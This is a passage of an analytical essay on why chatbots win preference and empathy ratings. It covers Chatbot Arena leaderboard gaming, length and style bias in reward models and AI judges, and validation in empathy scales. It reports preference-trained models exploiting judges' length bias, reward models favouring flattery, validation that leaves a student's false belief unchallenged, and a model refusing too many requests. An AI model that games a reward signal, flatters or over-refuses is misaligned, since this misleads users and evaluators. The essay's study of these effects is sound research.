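Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames, and Arena tells users that their feedback can influence which models "move forward". In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations, partly to improve their models for users' preferences.

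*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models. The researchers found that some developers tested many private versions of a model at once and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and competes with the companies they criticize.

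A developer that picks its highest-scoring version can benefit from luck in the votes or from voters really liking that version more. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, so luck could explain much of the second difference too.

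Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much luck inflates scores in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from privately testing 10 versions in one part of the paper, but about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. Arena responded that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

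New votes remove luck, but not an advantage gained by suiting the voters' tastes. Arena considers such an advantage legitimate. It argues that any substantial rise in score must come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This argument treats voters' approval as the quality being measured. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) reports that the organizers also defended developers' access to the site's data on the grounds that it helps them optimize for the preferences of millions of people. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the organizers' first replies to criticism of the leaderboard avoided the main problem, that publishing only the best of dozens of versions rewards developers for gaming the system.

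In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on data from the site. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check broader ability.

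| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether the model's open-ended answers became clearer or more useful. The model may instead have learned from the data to write better answers.

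Arena's main objection to the experiment is that no people voted in it. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely follow those from human votes, but it doesn't measure how voters would react to the model. The model may also have gained from practice on similar questions, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues received through the site appeared again word for word in January 2025. The experiment shows that data from the site can raise a win rate, but it used SFT, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

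LMArena has since begun marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before its release, until enough new votes arrive. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. These rules reduce the effects of luck and secrecy, but they don't stop developers from learning what voters like.

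Arena now sells AI companies detailed analyses of their models based on its community's feedback, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a 2026 TechCrunch report. It is not clear from these accounts how much of this feedback enters the training of any particular model. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably making active use of the data, which is a plausible inference.

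Arena voters compare models with one another, not with physicians or novelists, so this evidence doesn't measure how much preference training helps a model when it is compared with people. It does show that developers can learn one group's tastes before that group judges their models, and that they have reason to do so.

### Health professionals and laypeople in intensive care

Researchers can test whether raters' tastes matter by giving the same texts to different kinds of raters. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) did this at a Japanese university hospital. The researchers wrote three scenarios about patients near the end of life in intensive care, with 15 questions that a patient or relative might ask. Each question received three answers in Japanese: one written by an intensive-care physician,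 one written by ChatGPT running GPT-5, and one drafted by ChatGPT and revised by another physician.

The raters were 15 physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care. They saw the three answers to each question together, in random order and without labels, and scored them from 1 to 5. The health professionals also scored medical validity. The table shows the median of the raters' average scores:

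| Measure and raters | Physician alone | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT draft revised by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, 30 health professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, 15 laypeople | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Medical validity, 30 health professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

In the main analysis, neither group of raters scored ChatGPT and the physicians significantly differently on empathy. In a second analysis, which used every individual rating, the health professionals rated ChatGPT 0.12 points higher than the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24), and the laypeople rated it 0.22 points higher (0.04 to 0.40). Laypeople may therefore have favored ChatGPT slightly, but the gap between the two groups was only a tenth of a point and, with 15 lay raters, could easily be chance.

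ChatGPT's usual advantage vanished among these health professionals, but it was also small among laypeople reading the same answers. The texts themselves therefore probably explain more of the result than any difference in taste between the professionals and the annotators. The physicians who wrote answers had more than ten years of clinical experience, were certified in intensive care, and had instructions to write empathetically. ChatGPT's answers were also shorter than theirs, which is unusual in these comparisons. Raters saw all three answers together, so the much better revised drafts may have made the other two look worse. Kokita and colleagues can't tell whether those drafts did well because of ChatGPT's contribution or because any text improves when a second writer revises it.

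Ayers and colleagues' raters were also health professionals, yet they clearly favored ChatGPT, as did the laypeople in Ruben and colleagues' study. Professionals and laypeople broadly agreed in both settings, but the AI's advantage over hurried forum replies differed greatly from its advantage over careful answers from specialists. This suggests that who wrote the human text matters more than whether the rater works in health care.

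Health professionals may share the annotators' taste in bedside manner, since medical training need not make people dislike warm replies. Professional writers judging fiction could differ more from the annotators in taste. A more direct test would measure raters' tastes instead of inferring them from their jobs. Researchers could have each rater choose between pairs of human-written replies, check how often those choices match the predictions of a reward model trained on annotators' judgments, and then have the rater compare AI replies with human ones. If the critics are right that shared tastes help the AI win, the raters who agree least with the reward model should favor the AI least.

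## How much of the advantage is length and formatting

In Ayers and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote four times as many words as the physicians. Of the rival explanations for such a win, length is the easiest to measure, and researchers have studied it closely. But most of their evidence comes from comparisons between chatbots, and only part of it applies to comparisons between chatbots and people.

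### Why longer answers tend to win

A longer answer usually contains more information. In the exchange about bleach, ChatGPT listed the symptoms that call for medical attention, which the physician left out. A rater who preferred ChatGPT's reply for that reason was responding to its substance. Headings and lists can also help a worried reader find the part they need.

Length also suggests effort. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to take more effort, even when an AI had written them. It is reasonable to infer effort from length when the writer is human, since writing four paragraphs takes a busy physician several minutes, but a chatbot writes them in seconds.

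Checking an answer is slow work, so raters may go by how fluent and confident it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors slip past them as a result. They had chatbots summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, sometimes under a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

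| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but the gap between the two counts is large.

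Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. It is unclear which caused which, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. In a related experiment, ratings also rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

### Length as a shortcut in training

If annotators favor longer answers even slightly, preference training can exaggerate that preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case of this in the open models of the time. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by RLHF on three sets of preference data. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from something other than length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word), calculated the gain within each bin, and averaged the results.

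| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred answer was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT) | 100 to 230 | 2.0% | 55.7% |
| Upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) | 203 to 257 | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| Artificial preferences for conversations (RLCD) | 59 to 94 | 27.2% | 63.1% |

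The 2.0% is probably too low, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same length bins. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15.1%.

WebGPT annotators favored longer answers much less strongly than the reward model did. They chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, while the reward model's scores correlated 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for most comparisons and became confident for a minority in which the longer answer had usually won. Their confident errors nearly always favored the longer answer.

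Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded an answer only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, nearly as often as they preferred the model trained with ordinary RLHF (58%).

The model trained on length alone also improved in some other way, so length alone doesn't explain its wins. Its answers averaged only 118 tokens, compared with 100 for the SFT version. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

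These models were small, and the judges were AIs, which may favor length. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges and attributed about a third of their larger summarizer's lead over its SFT version to length.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Researchers who rank chatbots have developed ways to subtract the effect of length. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. A developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

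They first fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{models}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\Big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and m and b stand for the model and the baseline. The θ terms measure how good each model is apart from length. L is the length of an answer, s is the spread of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request x, which may affect the two models differently.

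Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, leave the other fitted terms unchanged, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 requests. This average is the length-controlled win rate.

They tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, competed against its own ordinary answers:

| Instruction | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
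|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Converting these win rates to reward gaps gives a rough estimate of the length effect. Correcting for length lowers the gap by about 0.5 for the detailed answers and raises it by about 0.9 for the concise ones. For comparison, the 78.6% win rate in Ayers and colleagues' study corresponds to a gap of about 1.3. The concise answers still lost after the correction, perhaps because a model told to be brief leaves out useful information.

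The correction changed many models' rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4% and rose five. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long as those of the June GPT-4, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The biggest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the test's bias.

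The corrected ranking also agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Arena ranking used in this comparison was not adjusted for length, so agreement probably improved because the AI judge had favored long answers more than the voters did.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

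Voters on Chatbot Arena liked long answers too. In August 2024 the site introduced a correction for this, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. They add style terms to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

The two models' scores are s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>. Each z<sub>k</sub> is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight voters give that feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Estimating the scores and weights together removes from each model's score the credit for votes that the style terms can explain.

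Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33).

Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting mattered much less. With style controlled, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

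Style may not be the only reason these models moved. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes GPT-4o-mini's use of lists and line breaks, but also notes that Claude refused too many requests. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings more than any other error. Because refusals also tend to be short, the length term could include some of the penalty for refusing, which is a failure of substance. The adjustment would then overrate a model that refuses often.

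The list of features to control for also depends on what researchers think to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. A cheerful tone is plausibly just style on a leaderboard of general assistants, but controlling for sentiment in a study of empathy could remove much of what the study was meant to measure.

### When reward models overshoot human taste

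Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of reward models and people more directly. They studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in chatbot prose. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to add more of it while changing as little else as possible. It then rewrote the new version without the feature, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Three people and several reward models judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

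Reward models tended to choose the response with more of a given feature, with an average correlation of +0.36 across the five features. People had a slight tendency to choose the response with less of it, with an average correlation of −0.12. Across all the pairs, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often, but this agreement was an exception. Reward models and people disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, where the models went against the human majority in more than half the pairs. Commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

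Human preferences in the training data may still have started some of these habits. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise. When a rewrite added only jargon, people liked it less than in the training data.

These findings complicate the critics' argument, because a model that learns to write at greater length than people want should lose comparisons judged by human raters. If training acted only through a feature with these two correlations, the earlier approximation for the gain in raters' approval would give a tiny loss at β = 0.5, about 0.5 × 0.36 × (−0.12), or −0.02 standard deviations. A stylistic feature can explain a chatbot's win only if the study's raters like it too.

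An experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows that shorter answers can win more approval. They balanced the Stack Exchange data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The model trained on the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and AI judges preferred it to the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. When they balanced the conversation data in the same way, the resulting model won only 44% of the time.

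In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the original answers were already complete, and the rewritten ones were deliberately made longer without being more informative. A two-sentence reply from a busy physician may not be complete to begin with. Even if readers' approval peaked at 150 words, they could still find a chatbot's 211-word answer far more appealing than a physician's 52-word one.

### Length in comparisons with people

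A small study, *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), compared replies from chatbots and health professionals in nine situations that call for compassion, such as telling a patient that the hospital has lost a blood sample. Thirty people rated replies from GPT-3.5, Claude and a professional to each situation, without knowing the sources. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5, and the professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies generally scored higher, and length accounted for about 48% of the variation in the replies' average scores.

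The 48% figure pools all 27 replies. Chatbots wrote 18 of them, generally the longer ones, so length would have predicted ratings in this sample even if raters had cared only about some other quality of the chatbots' replies. The figure therefore doesn't show that length caused 48% of the chatbots' lead. Comparing longer and shorter replies from the same source would have been more informative.

Formatting probably had little effect on the result. The chatbots often answered with lists of advice on what to do, but the researcher kept only the words they suggested saying to the person.

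Length and content went together in the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies. In the highest-rated reply, Claude apologized to a patient frustrated by a long wait in the emergency department, explained the delay, and offered a blanket, water, snacks and regular updates. In the lowest-rated reply, about the lost blood sample, a professional wrote a few short sentences saying that the sample had clotted and the staff would need another, with the apology "Sorry about that." Padding that message to the length of Claude's wouldn't have made it as considerate, though Claude didn't have to carry out what it offered.

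The professionals also had little reason to write more. They were paid modestly and finished all nine replies in 8 to 15 minutes, less than two minutes each.

The AI had no real advantage in length in Kokita and colleagues' study of intensive care or Zhang and colleagues' blind comparison of news summaries, and it scored about the same as the human writers in both. We would expect this if length were a large part of the AI's usual advantage. But the human writers in both studies also took more care than volunteers on a forum, so the even scores could be due as much to that care as to length.

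### What an adjustment for length removes

Suppose raters give 200-word AI replies an average score of 4.0 and 50-word human replies an average of 2.5. Suppose also that, among replies from the same source, scores rise by 0.4 points for every additional 50 words. The AI's extra 150 words then account for 1.2 points of the 1.5-point gap, leaving 0.3 points after adjusting for length.

Whether 0.3 is the right answer depends on what the extra words are:

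| What the extra words contain | The AI's real lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Padding that raters mistake for care | 0.3 |
| Useful material, such as a warning sign or an acknowledgment of fear | 1.5 |
| Half padding and half useful material, by effect on the score | 0.9 |

The ratings and word counts are identical in all three cases, so the regression gives 0.3 every time.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step through which a model's identity affects the verdict. Removing its effect makes sense when comparing two chatbots, because a user could ask either one to be brief. When a chatbot is compared with physicians, a defender of the ratings can object to this adjustment because having the time and patience to write 200 words is part of what the chatbot offers. A critic can reply that this is an advantage in stamina and shouldn't count as empathy.

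Longer replies may also score higher even if length itself doesn't influence raters. Physicians who care more might write replies that are both longer and better, and adjusting for length would then attribute the effect of their care to word count. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, noting that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better.

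Adjusting for length is also difficult when human and AI replies hardly overlap in length, as in Ayers and colleagues' study. It requires assuming that a trend among short replies continues for much longer ones. In the invented example, if extra words stopped helping at 100, length would account for only 0.4 points of the gap, and the AI would still lead by 1.1.

Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit this kind of assumption. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did much better than the baseline at about the same length. The model's ordinary win rate was then 3.7%, but its length-controlled rate, in a version without safeguards, was 25.9%. The formula attributed the shortened answers' losses to length and predicted that they would do well at full length. Limiting the length term reduced the rate to 12.2%. An adjustment could similarly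 overrate hurried physicians by treating a careless two-line reply as a good reply that happens to be short.

Experiments can separate these possibilities better than regressions can, because the researcher controls what the extra words contain. In the invented example, researchers could add 50 words of padding to the human replies. If this raised scores by only 0.1 points, and each further 50 words did the same, length alone would explain 0.3 points of the gap and leave 1.2. Researchers could also cut the chatbot's replies to 50 words, or pay physicians to write 200. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers come closest to the padding experiment, but their participants judged answers to general questions, and a frightened patient may value a few extra sentences that someone asking about exercise would not.

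## Validation and reassurance scored as empathy

In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study of replies to Reddit posts, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4 Turbo all scored higher for empathy than paid freelancers. Length doesn't explain the models' lead. The freelancers averaged 234 words per reply and GPT-4 Turbo wrote as much, but Llama 3.1 averaged only 147 words and Qwen 2.5 averaged 166.

The raters must have been responding to something else in these replies, perhaps validation, which means telling people that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right. Critics suspect that raters count validation as empathy even when the situation doesn't warrant it. Defenders can answer that validation is a large part of how people express empathy in writing.

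### The items that raters answer

Ayers and colleagues measured empathy with a single question, but some later studies use several. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked how far a reply reflected the emotional state described, how compassionate it was, and how impersonal it was (reverse-scored). In one experiment they also measured perceived responsiveness, a construct from research on close relationships, with three items each for understanding, validation and caring. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, had people imagine receiving an abusive comment online and rate supportive replies on statements such as "I feel heard".

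Suppose a reply consists of one sentence, "It makes sense that you feel this way." It could earn credit on most of these measures:

| Measure | Items or behaviors | Credit for the sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Reflects the emotional state, is compassionate, is not impersonal | Some, mainly for compassion |
| Responsiveness: understanding | Paraphrasing, inquiring further, expressing understanding | Some |
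| Responsiveness: validation | Agreeing, validating feelings, using exclamations and judgments | Yes |
| Responsiveness: caring | Expressing emotion, offering comfort, stressing a shared stake in the outcome | Little |
| Feeling heard | "I feel heard," "I feel listened to," "I feel understood" | Probably, if it seems sincere |
| Emotional validation | "Feels my emotions" and similar items | Probably |
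| Action orientation | "Recommends taking action to resolve the issue" and a similar item | No |

The sentence would fit almost any message, and none of these items measures whether the reply is right about the situation. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' validation items include agreeing with the person, so a reply could score higher by agreeing with someone who is mistaken. Only one of the nine behaviors on their responsiveness scale involves asking the person a question.

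### Coding the text

Instead of asking for an overall impression, researchers can look for particular behaviors in a reply. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed a coding scheme for this called EPITOME, adapted from scales for face-to-face therapy and everyday interaction. Coders score three behaviors from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The examples are possible replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

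- **Emotional reactions** express warmth or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong.
- **Interpretations** communicate an understanding of the person's feelings. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- **Explorations** probe what the person has left unstated. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

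A stock reassurance therefore earns 1 point out of 6, and a reply that only gives advice earns none. A third of the points are for questions.

Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on about 10,000 replies coded in this way and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer-support network. Strongly empathic replies received 45% more likes from the people seeking support than replies without empathy. The exception was replies with strong explorations, meaning questions, which got 44% fewer likes than replies with no explorations but 47% more responses.

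A like resembles an annotator's approval, so preference training on similar judgments could teach a model to ask fewer questions. But the TalkLife figures are correlations, and people may have replied simply because someone asked them a question, so more replies don't show that they felt better.

Questions seem to do better when people judge whole conversations. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people comfort an AI playing someone in trouble. Their scoring scheme gives credit for encouraging the person to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding, and subtracts for unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself.

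Feedback from an AI coach raised participants' scores for encouraging elaboration by 0.59 standard deviations and for validation by 0.47, and reduced unsolicited advice by 0.57. Independent raters judged conversations with these changes more empathic. But the coaching changed several behaviors at once, so the result doesn't show how much the raters valued questions in particular.

Coding the text also has a practical advantage. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviors and less about subjective qualities. Crowdworkers were much less reliable than language models. But coding measures only the empathy a reply expresses, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge may differ from the empathy a recipient perceives.

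### Ten tactics and one template

Gueorguieva and colleagues coded replies phrase by phrase for ten tactics: emotional expression ("I'm so sorry"), validation ("That makes sense"), empowerment ("You've got this"), reappraisal ("This is temporary"), paraphrasing, information, advice, self-disclosure, offers of help, and questions. Their two studies cover 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones.

In Study 1, human coders identified the tactics used in replies by the freelancers and three models. Each model used validation in 90% to 96% of its replies, paraphrasing in at least 97% and advice in at least 89%. No model asked questions in more than 11% of its replies. The freelancers disclosed a personal experience in 17% of their replies, which the models never did. Replies by both people and models averaged between five and six different tactics, but the models' replies were more alike, mainly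 because the models kept using the same few tactics.

They also tended to use them in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe this order with a regular expression, a formula for finding patterns in text. Its shortest version has four steps:

1. An optional expression of emotion
2. Any mixture of paraphrasing and validation
3. An optional expression of emotion or empowerment
4. Any mixture of advice, information and paraphrasing

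The full template can continue with a mixture of validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal, followed by another round of step 4, and can then repeat both. In Study 2, the researchers tested it on newer models and on popular Reddit comments:

| Writers | Average words | Replies that match the template | Share of a matching reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 83% | 85% |
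| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 147 | 85% | 90% |
| Study 1: Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 90% | 92% |
| Study 1: freelancers | 234 | 40% | 82% |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 179 | 69% | 88% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 168 | 83% | 91% |
| Study 2: Qwen 3 | 120 | 60% | 81% |
| Study 2: Reddit users | 183 | 6% | 90% |

Study 2 is the fairer test because Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from the replies in Study 1. But Study 2 relied on an AI model for coding, and the model's labels for validation matched the human coders' only moderately well.

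The comparison is also between a single model and 27 freelancers, each of whom may have had a favorite pattern. Comparing each freelancer's replies with one another could reveal these patterns. The researchers also gave different instructions, asking the models to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter and the freelancers to write at any length as a close friend.

Gueorguieva and colleagues call the template "well-liked", but they didn't test whether it predicts ratings. The models' replies usually followed the template and also scored well, but this doesn't show that the template caused the high scores. A better test would be to compare ratings for the 40% of freelancers' replies that matched the template with ratings for the 60% that didn't.

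The template seems more likely to explain part of GPT-4 Turbo's lead than all of it. The model scored 0.47 points higher than the freelancers on a five-point scale and followed the template 43 percentage points more often. For the template to explain the whole lead, replies that followed it would have to score about 1.1 points (0.47/0.43) higher than the rest, which would be a very large effect.

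The Reddit comments also show that readers can like other kinds of replies. The researchers chose the top-voted comment of at least 100 words under each post. Only 6% of these comments matched the template, and 68% included self-disclosure, which the models in Study 1 never used. Forum votes reflect more than empathy, though, and the researchers report empathy ratings only for Study 1.

They also didn't test whether preference training produced the template. They suggest that models may have picked up an effective set of behaviors during training, but they didn't compare versions of a model from different stages. SFT may have produced much of the template, since it greatly increased validation and related behaviors in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied.

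### One message and two replies

An invented example illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. A student writes, "I failed my nursing exam again. My family thinks I'm useless, and I'm dreading Sunday dinner."

A validating reply might be: "I feel so sad for you. It makes sense that you're dreading Sunday. You're not alone, and you'll get through this. Try to be kind to yourself this week."

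A questioning reply might be: "You've failed again, and now you're dreading Sunday. Have they told you you're useless, or is that what you're afraid they think?"

A coder could reasonably score them as follows:

| Measure | Validating reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, in order | Emotional expression, validation, paraphrasing, validation, empowerment, advice | Paraphrasing, question |
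| Matches the template | Yes, completely | No |
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 2 | 0 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 1 | 1 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0 | 2 |
| Kumar and colleagues' scheme | Credit for validation, possible penalty for advice | Credit for encouraging elaboration and showing understanding |
| Responsiveness: understanding | Paraphrases, expresses understanding | Paraphrases, inquires further |
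| Responsiveness: validation | Validates the dread | Little or no credit |
| Responsiveness: caring | Expresses emotion, offers comfort | Little or no credit |
| "I feel heard" | Likely | Depends on how the student takes the question |

Both replies score 3 out of 6 on EPITOME, but the validating reply scores much higher on the responsiveness scale, because two of the scale's three parts reward validation and caring.

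The validating reply doesn't question the student's belief about the family, so if the belief is false, the student will go to dinner still believing it. The questioning reply could reveal that the belief is false, but a student whose parents really have used the word "useless" may feel doubted. The quality of the question also depends partly on the student's answer, which someone rating a single reply never sees.

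### How much of the lead is validation

Ovsyannikova and colleagues tried to find out why people rate AI replies as more compassionate than human ones. Across four experiments, 556 people rated replies to short accounts of happy and unhappy experiences. GPT-4 wrote the AI replies, and the human replies came first from five online writers selected for their compassion and later from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

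The AI replies scored higher for compassion in every experiment, by 0.46 to 0.61 points on a five-point scale. The lead was larger for unhappy experiences than for happy ones (0.85 points against 0.32 in the first experiment). This fits the idea that reassurance raises the AI's scores, since unhappy people need it more.

In Study 4, 58 participants also rated responsiveness, knowing which replies came from an AI. The AI scored higher than the crisis volunteers by 0.24 points on understanding, 0.30 on validation and 0.55 on caring. Ovsyannikova and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference another variable explains, and found that responsiveness explained only part of the AI's lead in compassion.

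That result doesn't single out validation, because the analysis averaged the three parts of the scale, and the AI's lead was largest on caring. The same people also rated both compassion and responsiveness. Someone who has just called a reply compassionate will probably call it caring too, so responsiveness may be less a cause of the compassion scores than another measure of the same impression.

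Bergner and colleagues' study of verbal harassment compared models with mental health professionals as well as laypeople. They collected replies to six abusive comments, ranging from "You are an idiot" to death wishes. The laypeople wrote as if to a friend and the professionals as if to a patient. A new group of 431 people then imagined receiving one of the comments and rated one reply from each source, from 1 to 7:

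| Measure | GPT-4o | Laypeople | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 5.25 | 4.38 | 4.07 |
| Perspective-taking | 4.95 | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Action orientation | 5.22 | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.39 | 4.15 |
| Feeling able to cope | 5.45 | 3.96 | 3.83 |

Professionals scored significantly lower than laypeople on validation, but not on perspective-taking or action orientation. Bergner and colleagues suggest that professional norms may favor understanding and problem-solving over explicit validation. One professional asked someone who had received a mild insult, "What will make you feel better at the end of the day?" In its reply to a mild insult, GPT-4o first said it was sorry, then suggested a polite answer to send.

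If professionals hold back validation on purpose, a scale that rewards it will score their restraint as a lack of empathy. The evidence that they do is thin, though. Participants saw only 18 replies from professionals and 18 from laypeople, and GPT-4o's scores for the full set of replies showed no significant difference in validation between the two groups.

GPT-4o led both groups of people by more on action orientation than on validation. Adjusting for length didn't change the main results. Participants had imagined being unsure how to respond to the comment, so they had good reason to value practical suggestions. A reply containing only such suggestions would score zero on EPITOME.

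GPT-4o's scores as a judge also showed a much wider gap in validation than people's scores did. GPT-4o rated the models' replies 3.3 points above the laypeople's, while the participants rated GPT-4o's replies only 0.9 points above the laypeople's. The two comparisons used different sets of replies, and GPT-4o was scoring some of its own. Still, a developer who trained a model with such a judge might reward validation more heavily than people would.

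### When a feeling is valid and a belief is not

There is a good case for crediting validation. Kumar and colleagues draw on communication research in which validation helps people feel heard and dismissing their emotions makes them feel unheard. They also found that people's self-reported empathy was unrelated to how well they expressed it, so someone can care a great deal and still not show it in a reply.

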